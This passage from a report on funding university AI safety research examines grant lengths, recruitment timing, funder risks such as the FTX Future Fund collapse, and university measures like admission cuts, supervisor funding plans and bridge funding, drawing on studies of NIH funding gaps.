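Funders with no formal connection can also face the same financial risks. Coefficient Giving's largest donors made their fortune at Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, made his at Google. A steep fall in technology shares could leave both funders with less to give in the same year, and AI companies might cut their academic grants at the same time.

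### Months lost to recruitment

The arithmetic so far assumes that the student arrives on the day the first grant starts. For a new PhD student, the Alignment Project's 2025 timetable made that almost impossible. The institute planned to announce its decisions between 5 and 19 November. It gave successful applicants a week to sign the funding agreement and wanted projects to start within two weeks of signing. A team that heard on 19 November would have had to begin by about 10 December.

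Most new PhD students start in the autumn. An 18-month project that begins in December 2025 ends in June 2027, so a student who arrives in autumn 2026 would have funding for eight or nine months, about a seventh of a five-year PhD. If a student costs $90,000 a year, the PI would have budgeted $135,000 for the full project but could spend only about $64,000. Because the institute pays in arrears, the university would not receive the remaining $71,000 unless the institute agreed to another use for it.

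Before the 2025 deadline, an applicant pointed out that the start date left no time to recruit anyone and that any delay would use up part of the project. The AI Security Institute answered that applicants could include recruitment time in the proposed timeline, and that it would not reject a strong proposal solely because of recruitment needs. It was also willing to consider later starts, including for new faculty members who were still hiring. When another applicant asked about starting in March 2026, the institute said it preferred an early start but would accommodate such requests where possible.

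How much this helps depends on the project length the PI proposes. If the project still lasts 18 months and recruitment takes the first nine, the student gets nine months of funding, the same as before. If the PI proposes 27 months, the student gets 18 months, but the project exceeds the 24 months the institute recommended. A September 2026 start would avoid the problem, but it is six months later than the March date the institute discussed, so a PI would need a clear agreement before relying on it.

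The actual timetable was slower. The institute publicly announced the first awards on 20 February 2026, although it may have told the successful teams earlier. An 18-month project that began in March would end around the beginning of September 2027, which would cover almost a full year for a student who started in autumn 2026. A three-month delay in the grant would therefore have helped this student.

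A slightly longer delay could have done real damage, because American departments usually take applications in December and settle their offers by mid-April. A PI who wins a grant in May has generally missed that cycle and must wait until autumn of the following year for a new student to start. An 18-month grant that starts in June 2026 would fund a student who arrives in September 2027 for only about three months.

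Postdocs can start in any month, so they lose less time. If it takes four months to advertise the post, interview candidates and wait for the successful one to leave another job, an 18-month grant still pays for 14 months of work. Visa applications can lengthen the delay. A PI can avoid it by spending the grant on a student already in the group, but then the grant doesn't pay for a new person to enter the field.

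Recruitment delay adds to the renewal risk. Suppose the student in the five-year example arrives nine months into the first two-year grant, and the PI can't get a no-cost extension. The grant pays for only 15 months of the student's time, and $67,500 goes unspent. Even if both later applications succeed, the student is nine months short of funding at the end.

The delay raises the expected shortfall from $129,600 to $197,100 when the chance of renewal is 60%, and from $35,100 to $102,600 when it is 90%. In the 90% case, the delay accounts for about two-thirds of the total shortfall. A PI with a reliable funder may therefore gain more from a flexible start date than from slightly better odds of renewal.

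### The Alignment Project's second round

A PI also needs a suitable call to be open at the right time. When the UK AI Security Institute announced its first 60 awards in February 2026, it wrote that applications for the next round would open that summer. The government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), gave the same timing. In March the institute still expected to reopen applications that summer, according to a notice on its *Our priority research areas*.

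By mid-August it had changed its plans. In a new notice on the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, it said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". But it expected to run other academic grant programmes and told researchers to check its grants page.

If the second round had opened in summer 2026 and kept to the first round's planned timetable, the institute would have made its decisions in November. A PI whose 18-month project ends in June 2027 would then have known about the next award seven months before the old one ended. If the next comparable call opens in summer 2027 instead, new money might arrive in December, leaving a funding gap of about six months, or $45,000 for one student. A PI who had relied on the February announcement would have learned of the change only in the summer, after a student admitted for that autumn had accepted the place.

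Unsuccessful applicants have also lost an opportunity. In 2025 the institute told them they could revise their proposals and resubmit them in future funding cycles. About 740 of the 800 applications failed, and those that missed the shortlist received no individual feedback. If the institute's other programmes have a different scope, some of these teams may have nowhere to submit a revised proposal.

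The institute didn't explain the change in its notice. One possible reason is that the first round used all the money. The fund began with £15 million and grew to £27 million as more partners joined, and the institute has since said that the first round awarded over £27 million. A second round of the same size would then have needed new contributions. The extra money helped the first cohort, but spending it in the first round may have left less for renewing their grants.

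The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) reports that the UK government announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* (2026) says the money is intended to support the institute's testing and research. That could include grants to universities, but the institute must also pay its own large technical staff, so a department can't yet count on any of the money for a student's stipend.

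Any estimate of the chance of renewal should include the chance that the call won't open. Suppose the next call has a 75% chance of opening in time, and a group that applies has an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of renewal is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%, as in the first example. But ten students in ten separate projects don't face ten independent 60% chances, because there is a 25% chance that the call doesn't open in time and all ten lose their funding at once, however good their work is.

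The PI can influence the 80% somewhat by publishing good papers and writing a strong proposal, but has almost no control over the 75%. A funder can stop a programme without being in difficulty, as the pause in the Future of Life Institute's fellowships also shows.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A funder can also fail before it has paid the grants it approved. The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It launched in February 2022 and within months committed well over $100 million to areas that included AI safety and pandemic prevention. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

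University researchers awaiting payment now had approved grants they had no realistic way to collect. If they had already offered somebody a post, the university still had to decide whether to honor the offer.

Researchers who had already received their money might have to return it. In a US bankruptcy, the people managing the failed company's estate can try to recover certain payments, which can include donations, made in the two years before the filing. State law sometimes allows them to go back further. A group that had spent its grant on salaries might therefore have to find other money to repay it.

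Stanford University announced in 2023 that it would return all the gifts it had received from FTX and related organisations, a total of about $5.5 million according to the FTX estate. Most of that money was for pandemic research, so the case is only indirect evidence about AI safety groups. Stanford is one of the richest universities in the world, and a smaller institution could have found repayment much harder, particularly if it had already used the money to pay students.

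The earlier arithmetic leaves out the risk to the first grant. If the funder collapses after paying for only one year and nobody replaces it, the shortfall is $360,000 for one student and $3.6 million for ten, compared with at most $2.7 million when only the renewals are at risk. Payment in advance reduces this danger but doesn't always remove it, because the money may have to be repaid.

No one seems to have published a count of the university students and postdocs who lost funding, so the damage FTX's collapse did to academic research is hard to judge. Some groups probably found replacement funding. Open Philanthropy, then the largest remaining funder in the field, invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants.

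At the same time, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its programmes on long-term risks, including AI, while it worked out how much more selective it needed to be. A PI who had never taken money from FTX could still have faced a slower or stricter decision that winter.

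## How universities and supervisors limit their risk

Grants often end before students finish, so a university department can protect itself by admitting fewer students, requiring supervisors to show where the money will come from, or keeping teaching posts in reserve. A supervisor who can't meet the department's conditions can spend a grant on something other than a student.

No study appears to have measured how often AI safety grantees take any of these measures. Most of the written policies come from biology, medicine and other laboratory sciences, and AI safety academics have published very little about how they manage the problem. The effect of these policies on a two-year AI safety grant must therefore mostly be inferred.

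### Admitting fewer students

A dean or provost can limit a university's commitments immediately by offering fewer PhD places. Many American universities did so in 2025 and 2026, after federal agencies cancelled existing research grants and slowed new ones. The Trump administration had also tried to cap NIH's payments for indirect costs at 15%, although a court put the cap on hold.

Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 large research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, the second substantial fall in a row. Some universities now let a department admit new students only if it knows it has enough federal or other money to support them. Others, which Miller and Smith don't name, have paused doctoral admissions entirely, including in AI. Miller and Smith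 both work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for federal research funding.

In *A message from President Kornbluth about funding and the talent pipeline*, MIT's president said that departments had become cautious about admitting graduate students because PIs would not have the money for more if federal grants kept falling. Federally funded research on campus had dropped by more than 20% in a year, and so had the number of new federal awards. Kornbluth's figure of a 20% fall in graduate students was for new enrolments, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported it as a fall in MIT's total number. MIT enrolled nearly 500 fewer graduate students that autumn, according to UA.News' *MIT cuts graduate program enrollment by 20%*. The article also reports Kornbluth's explanation that MIT wanted to avoid leaving students without funding partway through a doctorate.

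Other universities made similar or larger cuts. The figures below for Pennsylvania and Delaware come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn cut doctoral student admissions by 20%* (2025), those for Brown and Chicago from Yale Alumni Magazine, and the one for Harvard from Harvard Magazine's *FAS Cuts Science Ph.D. Admissions By Half*.

| University | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | New graduate students, 2026 against 2024, without the business school and one master's programme | Down nearly 20%, or about 500 |
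| Harvard, science departments | PhD admissions for 2026 | Down 50% |
| Pennsylvania | New doctoral students, 2025 against 2024 | From 656 to 527, down 20% |
| Delaware | Offers of admission, 2025 against 2024 | From 901 to 725, down 19.5% |
| Brown | PhD admissions for 2026, planned | Down 20% |
| Chicago | Total PhD enrolment by 2030–31, planned | Down 30% |

None of these figures is for computer science alone. Harvard's computer scientists, for instance, belong to its engineering school, so the cut in the science departments may not apply to them.

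Harvard had planned to go further, cutting PhD admissions over two years by 75% in the sciences, about 60% in the arts and humanities, and at least half in the social sciences (The Harvard Crimson, 2025). The philosophy department, which normally admits five or six students a year, would have had four places across the two years, according to Daily Nous' *Harvard Cuts PhD Admissions* (2025). The dean reduced the science cut after departments objected and the government restored most of Harvard's frozen grants. She acknowledged that this added some financial risk, and the faculty set aside an extra $250 million to keep research going.

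Science programmes at Harvard could also ask for an exception to the 50% cut, and the dean's office would consider their non-federal funding. Under a rule like that, a philanthropic grant for AI safety might help a programme get an extra PhD place. A two-year grant would make a weaker case than a four-year one, because the programme would still have to explain who would pay for the rest of the PhD.

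A smaller intake also creates problems for the department. At the University of Pennsylvania, 22 heads of graduate programmes objected that they already had too few students to cover their courses. Douglas Jerolmack, a geophysicist there, had lost no grants, but he took no new doctoral students because he was keeping four people in his lab for another year after their next jobs or places had disappeared.

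A department doesn't fully control the size of its intake, because applicants decide whether to accept. One biomedical group at Pennsylvania made 40% fewer offers, but most of the people it chose accepted, so its intake fell by less. This may help explain why Yale Alumni Magazine gives Pennsylvania's cut as 33%, while the number of students who arrived fell by only 20%.

These cuts had other causes besides grant uncertainty. MIT also faces an 8% tax on its endowment returns, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences had a $350 million deficit that its leaders described as structural. Doctoral applications from abroad fell by 21% across the 55 universities. But applications from Americans rose by 3%, and universities still admitted fewer Americans, so weaker demand can't fully explain the cuts.

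Early surveys missed much of the decline in PhD admissions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience Ph.D. programs adjust admissions in response to U.S. funding uncertainty* reports responses from 21 leading programmes in early 2025, nine of which planned to admit roughly their usual number. Harvard, Duke and Chicago were among the nine, but by the end of the year all three universities were reducing PhD admissions in at least some programmes or planning to. The number of first-year physics graduate students fell by 270 in autumn 2025, which the American Institute of Physics calls the largest yearly drop since 1994 outside the pandemic.

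### Making the supervisor show the money first

Some departments keep their places open but ask each supervisor for a funding plan. The biology department at Virginia Tech gives faculty a table with a row for every student and employee in the lab and a column for every term from autumn 2025 to autumn 2028. The supervisor fills each cell with a grant number or "GTA" (graduate teaching assistantship).

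A PI with a two-year grant that began in autumn 2025 could enter that grant's number in the first six of those ten columns. Another grant or a teaching post would have to cover the last four. The department can therefore see the funding gap before it admits anyone, and it can refuse admission if too many labs want teaching posts in the same term.

The Graduate Program in Neuroscience at the University of British Columbia also asks for a signature. In its *Financial Commitment Form for a Doctoral Student* (2024), the supervisor accepts an obligation to provide full support and shows how each of the first four years will be funded. A fellowship counts only if the student already has it. But the form has no space for a grant's end date, so a supervisor could apparently enter a research assistantship for years three and four without yet having the grant that would pay for it.

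A plan can also become more expensive after it is signed. The 2024 form set a minimum of C$26,000 a year, and the University of British Columbia has raised its minimum to C$40,000 from September 2026 for students in years one to four. If the increase applies to students who had already started, a supervisor who signed at the old minimum in 2024 could owe up to C$28,000 more for years three and four.

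The forms differ most in who pays if the supervisor's plan fails:

- At Mount Sinai's medical school, the supervisor accepts the stipend, tuition and fees until the student defends the thesis, according to Mount Sinai's *Dissertation Advisor / MTA Declaration Form*. The supervisor can appeal if funds lapse unexpectedly.
- For biomedical students whom a single professor sponsors, Vanderbilt University's *Faculty sponsored direct admit students* gives that professor full financial responsibility, and the department chair must confirm in advance that the department will pay if the professor loses funding.
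- In Duke Graduate School's *Statement of Financial Support for Graduate Student Advisors*, the supervisor pays first. The next in line is whichever department or unit normally receives the indirect costs from the supervisor's grants.

Duke's rule seems fair because the unit that gains from a grant also takes on some of its risk. It works less well when a philanthropic grant pays little overhead. If 10% of a two-year, $180,000 award goes to indirect costs, the unit receives $18,000 but may have to find $270,000 for the student's last three years. At the full Texas rate, it would receive about $61,000, which is still far too little. A department could therefore reasonably ask more questions about an AI safety grant than about a federal grant of the same length.

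At Michigan State University's education college, the *Policy on Funding Graduate Assistants when Grants End Mid-Semester* requires the department to name another account that will pay the student for the rest of the term. Otherwise, the student receives notice of termination. The department can't assume that the grant will get a no-cost extension. If the principal investigator's department won't pay and isn't comfortable with terminating the student, it can't appoint the student on the grant.

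One computing PhD programme, described in *Advisor agreements and funding plans*, asks for a funding plan only after admission. The student and supervisor agree on funding by the end of the first semester, and the supervisor then files a plan that names the sources. This helps the programme spot a problem early, but by then it has already admitted the student.

All these checks probably favour senior professors with several grants. A new PI whose only funding is a two-year AI safety award will have more blank cells in the table, however good the project is.

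### Guaranteeing support and falling back on teaching

A university can also take on the risk itself. Stanford's provost confirmed in a letter to the graduate workers' union that PhD students in good academic standing receive year-round funding for up to five years (Martinez, 2024). If a student's supervisor loses a grant, the university still has to honour that commitment.

The computer science college at UMass Amherst makes a weaker promise. It guarantees an assistantship for five years to students whose latest admission letter says so, as long as they make adequate progress "and funds are available". It expects research grants to provide most of the support. Students therefore carry part of the risk, because the college could run short of money in the same year as their supervisor.

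When a research grant ends, the usual fallback is a teaching assistantship. The department decides who gets one and pays for it from its teaching budget. The student keeps a stipend but may have to teach up to 20 hours a week, which can delay the thesis and so make the PhD more expensive.

Teaching posts often leave the summer unfunded. UMass Amherst's own assistantships cover twelve months for new students but only the two academic semesters in later years. If a supervisor relies on a teaching post to support a student, the neuroscience programme in British Columbia requires the supervisor to pay for May to August separately. A science department at UT Austin (2016) called summer support "the weakest link" in its system because it had no teaching assistantships in those months.

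Teaching posts still save a PI a lot of money. A Texas research assistant's pay and benefits for three summer months cost about $13,000 at 2022 prices, so three summers cost about $39,000 before indirect costs. In the report's opening example, teaching posts could reduce the PI's shortfall from $270,000 to closer to $40,000, while the department's teaching budget covers the rest of each year.

Teaching posts work as a fallback only if few students need them at once. Virginia Tech's biology department warned faculty that it can't place too many students in teaching posts beyond each lab's normal allotment. If several grants in a department lapse together, later applicants may find no posts left. Cuts in admissions, by contrast, leave more courses for each remaining student to teach. Jessa Lingel, who directs a programme at Pennsylvania, said it was having trouble finding graduate students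 to run courses.

The fallback may be more secure at public universities. An interviewee in Axios' *Grad school cuts are shrinking Ph.D. enrollment at Duke* (2025) argued that private universities treat PhD stipends as discretionary spending and cut them early, while public ones often have dedicated money for students who teach. But public universities have made cuts too. The University of Washington's astronomy department suspended PhD admissions for 2026–27, according to Axios' *The shrinking future of Ph.D.s* (2025).

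### Hiring someone for the length of the grant

A PI who can't promise five years of funding can hire a postdoc or research assistant on a contract that ends with the grant, usually with the department's approval. The department's commitment then ends soon after the money does. The AI Security Institute explicitly allows Alignment Project grants to pay the salary of a researcher on a fixed-term contract.

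Recruitment can use up the first months of a grant, but a PI can save that time by finding the person first. On his University of Edinburgh page, *Information for prospective group members*, a machine learning academic says he has no general funds for postdocs but might support a strong candidate's fellowship application or write a grant proposal that names the candidate. He adds that both routes need a long lead time and some luck. The candidate bears much of the wait, and the university commits to nothing until the money arrives.

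A fixed-term hire can still create a risk for students in the same group. Virginia Tech's biology department found that it had to see funding plans for postdocs, technicians and lab managers as well as students. If a PI spends the grant on a postdoc, an existing student may need a teaching post sooner, and the department would have to pay for it even if the PI had accurately described the postdoc as fully funded.

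The academic job market affects how much a postdoc loses when the contract ends. One postdoc in Jerolmack's lab was a finalist for three faculty jobs in 2025, and all three universities cancelled their searches. Jerolmack happened to have money to keep people for another year. A PI with a single two-year grant might not have been able to do that.

### Charging the PI's time, computing and travel

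A grant can also pay for a project without adding anyone to the group. At a webinar for Alignment Project applicants in August 2025, someone asked whether to budget for postdocs, who take time to recruit, or for the PI's time and related costs. The AI Security Institute answered that it had "no explicit preference" and that the budget should fit the project's needs.

The question shows that at least one applicant saw the PI's time as a way to avoid the recruitment problem, but not how many made that choice. The institute hasn't published how its 60 grantees divided their budgets between PIs, students and postdocs.

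For an American assistant professor on the public median of $129,000 for nine months, one summer month costs about $14,300. Charging two months each summer to a two-year grant of $180,000 uses about $57,000 before benefits and indirect costs. The rest can pay for computing, travel and part of an existing student's time. In year three, when the grant has ended, the professor has no stipend to pay and the university has no new employee.

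The mechanism is different in the UK, where the university already pays the PI all year, so a grant that covers part of that salary frees up university money. If a PI costs £100,000 a year, including pension and national insurance, and spends a fifth of their time on a two-year project, the grant repays £40,000, enough for nearly a year and a half of a UK studentship. If the department sets that money aside for the PI, a short grant can indirectly help pay for a student's later years. No AI safety academic seems to have described doing this, and a department might prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

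Computing is harder to save for later. Under the AI Security Institute's guidance for the Alignment Project, spending on licences and cloud computing must be proportionate to a project of four to six months. Grantees can buy perpetual licences only if they are cheaper than temporary ones. Any equipment they buy must be used for the project more than half the time, although a machine that outlasts the grant could still help the next student. Some grantees may not need to buy much, because the institute separately offers computing time from Amazon and other providers.

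This approach protects the university well but does little to increase the supply of researchers. The PI gets more time to work on AI safety, but the field has no more trained people when the grant ends than it had before, unless the money also supported somebody already in the group.

### Combining grants and describing the work more broadly

A PI can also spread one person's salary over several grants. Suppose a PI wins two grants of $180,000, each for two years, and supports a student at $90,000 a year. If the second grant begins when the first ends, the student has four years of funding, but the PI may spend most of the first two years waiting for a decision on the second. If the second begins a year earlier, the PI knows by the end of year one that the student has funding for three years.

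Because the two grants overlap, they end after three years instead of four, and the student loses a year of funding. The PI must spend the other $90,000 on something else before then, perhaps computing or a second student. The PI also can't charge the same month of work to both funders, so the student's project has to serve the aims of both grants.

Some supervisors recruit through several funding routes at once. In *Prospective students*, a Cambridge academic who works on "AI for good" sought one or two PhD students for autumn 2026, and another to share with Moritz Hardt, a researcher in Tübingen, through a joint programme. The page also gives the deadline for the Gates Cambridge Scholarship, which pays for a student's degree without using the supervisor's grants. The page doesn't mention grant length, so the benefit to the supervisor's budget is an inference.

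AI safety overlaps with ordinary machine learning research, so a general machine learning grant could often support a student who studies how to make models resist manipulated inputs or how to interpret the computations inside them. A PI could use that grant for the long, predictable part of a PhD and a short AI safety grant for a particular experiment. However, the PI has to describe the work truthfully to the general funder, which may want results that pull the thesis away from safety.

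Universities already adjust to the funding calls that are open. Kornbluth said that MIT researchers had submitted 176 proposals to the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science, and that MIT was seeking more money from industry. Research income from other sponsors had grown, but total sponsored research on campus was 10% smaller than a year earlier. There are fewer new federal awards to compete for, so a general grant is a less reliable backup for an AI safety student than it was in 2024.

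### Employing people through an outside non-profit

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that helps university groups working on risks to humanity's survival, including risks from AI. It can hire people for them, so the university doesn't have to. BERI chooses which groups to support and doesn't charge them. Between 2017 and its 2023 call for applications, BERI provided more than $6 million of support to projects at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

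Speed is one of the main attractions. Sawyer Bernath, who ran BERI at the time, gives examples in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022) that include a software engineer, a web developer and a research assistant hired for a month on two days' notice. A university would struggle to complete its own hiring process in two days, and three months of recruitment would use up half of a PI's six-month grant.

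BERI surveyed 58 of its university collaborators in January 2022, and 28 replied. BERI reports that they estimated 35% of the projects it helped would not have happened otherwise, and another 54% would have taken more time or effort. This is some of the only direct evidence from researchers in the field, but it probably overstates the charity's effect. BERI mostly surveyed people it had helped recently, and those who valued its help may have been more likely to reply.

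The outside employer takes on the contract, the payroll and any notice or redundancy pay. The worker may still face the same uncertainty, because the money comes from many of the same donors. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI had also received $100,000 from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that November.

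A non-profit can't take over a PhD student's whole position, since the student must enrol at a university to earn the degree. This approach suits engineers and short-term assistants better, though the university may still need to arrange building access, computer accounts and an agreement on who owns the work.

### Opening a faculty post only with a plan for later years

When a donor offers to fund a new professorship, a cautious university gets written agreement on who will pay after the gift ends. A dean or provost usually has to approve the post. Universities seldom publish such agreements, so it is hard to say how common they are in AI safety.

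Paying an assistant professor's salary for five years at the public median would cost a donor about $645,000. Over a thirty-year career, the university would have to pay roughly another $3.2 million, not counting raises or benefits. A credible plan would name the budget that will cover the salary from year six. For example, the department could use the gift to hire someone early, then fund the post from the salary line of a professor who retires.

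A five-year gift would run out just before the new professor's usual tenure decision. The university would then have a financial reason to refuse tenure to someone whose research was good, unless a written plan made it carry the risk, as it would for any other permanent post.

A funder can avoid the problem by paying for the research group and leaving the salary to the university. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, did this for David Krueger, who had recently joined the faculty at Cambridge. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes a grant of up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing at his new AI safety lab. The fund expected the lab to attract junior researchers and influence senior ones. Cambridge had already created the post, so when the grant ended, the students' funding would be at risk but Krueger's job would not.

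## Bridge funding and what happens to people in a funding gap

A PI whose grant will end before the next one arrives can ask the university to pay salaries until then. Many American universities keep a small fund for this. Under the University of Oklahoma's *Bridge Funding Investment Program*, the money must connect a grant that has expired, or soon will, with a new one the PI expects, so the university wants evidence that more money is coming before it pays.

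### How a university scheme works

Duke University offers bridge funding to faculty outside its medical school. A principal investigator (PI) can apply if a major, renewable federal award ended within the past 24 months or will end within the next four months. The PI must already have applied for a renewal or replacement and received a fundable score, meaning one at which the agency would normally pay, or similar evidence of support, such as encouragement from an agency official. PIs with more than $400,000 from other sources can't apply.

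Duke pays up to half of one year's project budget, with a maximum of $100,000. The provost's office provides 75% of this money and the PI's department or other unit provides 25%, which can come from the PI's own discretionary funds. The group can use the money to keep existing staff and trainees and to hire new PhD students, but not to pay the PI or hire anyone else.

If a two-year grant of $180,000 qualified, Duke would pay at most $45,000, which is six months of one student's costs. The provost would contribute $33,750 and the department $11,250. If the renewal took nine months to arrive, the PI would still need to find $22,500.

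UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Funding Guidelines* also set a limit of $100,000, to be spent within 12 months. The department and the research office each pay a quarter, and the academic affairs office pays half. The PI must have had at least three consecutive years of funding from a national agency or sponsor, and must have applied for further support before the earlier funding ran out. The award can pay research support staff but not tuition, so it wouldn't cover the full cost of a PhD student.

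Universities have different repayment rules for bridge funding. At UNC Charlotte, a PI who wins a new grant during the bridge period returns any unspent bridge money. An older scheme at the University of Illinois Chicago required recipients to repay the research office from future grants, according to UIC Today's *Grants program bridges funding gap caused by federal shutdown*.

Students and postdocs usually depend on their PI to request bridge funding for them. The University of Oregon's *Research Resilience Bridge Funding Support Program* doesn't accept applications from either group and tells PIs to request only the minimum needed to keep a defined project going.

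A PI with a two-year AI safety grant would not meet several of these requirements. Duke bridges only federal awards, and UNC Charlotte requires three years of funding, one more than the philanthropic grant provides. The University of Houston's Bridge Funds Program excludes new faculty without a sustained record of outside funding. Philanthropies don't usually give applicants a score to show a dean.

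Low indirect costs are another obstacle. West Virginia University's health sciences centre gives priority to grants that pay full indirect costs, because those grants supply much of its bridge fund (*WVU HSC Bridge Funding Grants*). The Medical University of South Carolina's college of medicine helps only when a renewal or follow-on grant that would have paid full indirect costs goes unfunded (MUSC, *Bridge Funding*). A Coefficient Giving grant, which caps indirect costs at 10%, would get lower priority in West Virginia and wouldn't qualify in South Carolina. Computer science departments may be more flexible than medical schools.

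### Why a no-cost extension is different

A no-cost extension helps only if a group has money left over. If a student on a two-year, $180,000 grant starts three months late, the PI has $22,500 left at the end, and an extension lets the PI spend it on the student's next three months. If the student starts on time and all the money has been spent, only bridge funding can cover the gap.

A PI will often need a no-cost extension of the old award before using bridge funding. Duke requires applicants to use any money left from the old award before spending the bridge money. UNC Charlotte doesn't allow no-cost extensions of the bridge award, so a PI who spends it too slowly can lose what is left.

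An extension can also leave a PI more exposed to a funding gap later. NIH awards its standard research grant, the R01, for at most five years. Tham (2023) found in *Science, interrupted* that R01s that had lasted six years, probably because of a one-year extension, were more likely to have a gap before renewal. Their PIs had already used the extra year and could not ask for it again.

NIH grantees can also use pre-award spending. A PI who knows that a grant is coming can ask to spend against it up to 90 days before it starts. A university administrator told Tham that PIs did this "quite often" but seldom saved old money for later. Pre-award spending can close a gap of up to three months, but only if the funder announces its decision early enough.

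### How far a lab cuts its spending

Tham used payment records from 31 universities to see what labs do when a grant renewal is late. All the labs won their renewals, but for some the new money started more than 30 days after the old grant expired. Tham compared these labs with labs whose funding continued without a break. Among labs with a single R01, 72 renewals were late and 284 were prompt.

From three months before the old grant expired to a year after, labs whose renewals came late spent 52% less from their NIH grants than labs with prompt renewals. In the worst month they spent 96% less, and they took about nine months to catch up. Some of the difference before the expiry date probably came from pre-award spending by the labs with prompt renewals rather than cuts by the late ones.

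Most of the reduction was in pay. In the month after the grant expired, late labs with one R01 paid 87% fewer people from their NIH grants, while late labs with several R01s paid 22% fewer. A year after expiry, postdocs from the late single-R01 labs were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant, and graduate students were 6 points less likely.

The records don't include universities' own money, so some of these people may have had bridge funding or a teaching post. The administrator thought internal funds were harder to get for staff than for other essential costs, such as live animals. Graduate students could teach or find another supervisor, but postdocs would have to look for a new job.

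Tham found no clear effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. A lab can keep writing up old results for months after its staff have left, so papers are a poor measure of how a funding gap affects it.

### Where the people go

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, tracked individual people by linking NIH grants to payroll data from 33 research universities, and then to US tax and census records. Their sample had about 4,200 people in 600 labs with one R01, and about 13,500 people in 1,200 labs with several. Over 20% of the renewals between 2005 and 2018 were more than 30 days late, and the median delay among those was 88 days.

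They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's employment changed after the old grant expired. This removes any constant difference between the groups, but it assumes that employment in both would have changed by the same amount if every renewal had been on time. That is plausible here because employment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the grants expired, and the labs with late renewals don't seem to have been weaker. Those with one R01 had published about 12 papers a year, compared with nine in the labs renewed on time.

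People in labs with one R01 were 3 percentage points more likely to have no US employment after a late renewal, and the difference lasted for at least five years. Tham and colleagues describe this as an increase of almost 40%, measured against the rise in promptly funded labs. In those labs, the share of people without US employment rose 8.1 points, from 4.2% in the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years after, and the extra 3 points are 37% of that rise.

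| Group | Change in chance of having no US employment | Change in earnings of those who stayed in US work |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, one R01 | Up 3.0 points | Down 20% |
| Graduate students and postdocs, one R01 | Up 6.1 points | Down 20% |
| Other non-faculty staff, one R01 | Up 2.6 points | Down 34% |
| Faculty, one R01 | No clear change | No clear change |
| All staff, several R01s | No clear change | Down 6%, weak evidence |

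The standard error of the estimate for graduate students and postdocs implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.7 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. At the estimated 6.1 points, a late renewal in a group of ten students and postdocs would leave, on average, fewer than one extra person without US work. The study combines students with postdocs, although students often have a departmental funding guarantee. Tham's spending figures suggest that postdocs are more exposed.

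About half of the extra people without US employment did not appear in the 2020 census, which suggests they had left the country. Among students and postdocs, the share was about 70%. Nearly all the extra students and postdocs also published less in biomedical journals, so they hadn't simply continued the same research abroad.

Students and postdocs were no more likely to move to better-paid jobs in industry. People who stayed in US employment were more likely to move to a new university job, and they earned about 20% less than their peers. The loss is about 16% after adjusting for how many times the PI had to resubmit the renewal, a rough measure of its quality. The earnings figures cover only people who had US earnings every year, so they leave out anyone who stopped working for a time.

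Some of the departures would have happened anyway. Right after a late renewal, people in the affected labs were about 5 percentage points less likely to work at a US university than people in labs renewed on time. Within two years the gap had closed, because students and postdocs routinely leave universities. The delay made people leave earlier and, judging by their pay, for worse jobs.

### Why short gaps did as much harm as long ones

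Tham and colleagues found that even short funding delays hurt people's employment and earnings. Delays of 30 to 90 days raised the chance of having no US employment by 4.5 percentage points. Delays of over 90 days raised it by 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Earnings fell by similar amounts in both cases. If universities bridged only short gaps, the harm should appear only in long ones. Tham and colleagues conclude that universities and PIs have trouble bridging even short gaps.

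The two employment estimates are imprecise and may differ only by chance, so they don't show that long gaps are harmless.

Uncertainty might also explain the result. When a grant expires, nobody in the lab knows whether the renewal will take six weeks or six months, so people start looking for other jobs. Tham and colleagues interviewed six PIs. One worked under a union contract that required staff to get six months' warning if funding was not yet secure. Another lost a technician, who had already moved to a new job by the time the money arrived.

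If uncertainty is the main cause, when a university promises bridge money may matter as much as the amount. UNC Charlotte typically takes about six weeks to decide, which is around half the median delay in the study. A PI who applies when the grant expires could spend that time not knowing whether the university will help.

The PIs whom Tham and colleagues interviewed thought bridge funding would be too small to keep their staff. They put more trust in a second large grant, to which they could move salaries. The results support them, since funding gaps had no detectable effect on employment for staff of labs with several R01s. The same reasoning applies to an AI safety group with two funders, provided that the two grants don't end in the same month.

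Late renewals have a smaller effect on the whole workforce than the figures for individual labs suggest, because most renewals arrive on time. Tham and colleagues estimate that delays explain the lack of US employment for about 5% of the people in their sample without it.

The study measures the effect of a delayed renewal, not of a lost grant, because it includes only R01s that were eventually renewed. People who worked for PIs whose renewals failed probably fared worse. The grants also lasted four or five years, so their staff had usually had a long period of stability before the delay.

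### Why university schemes came under strain in 2025 and 2026

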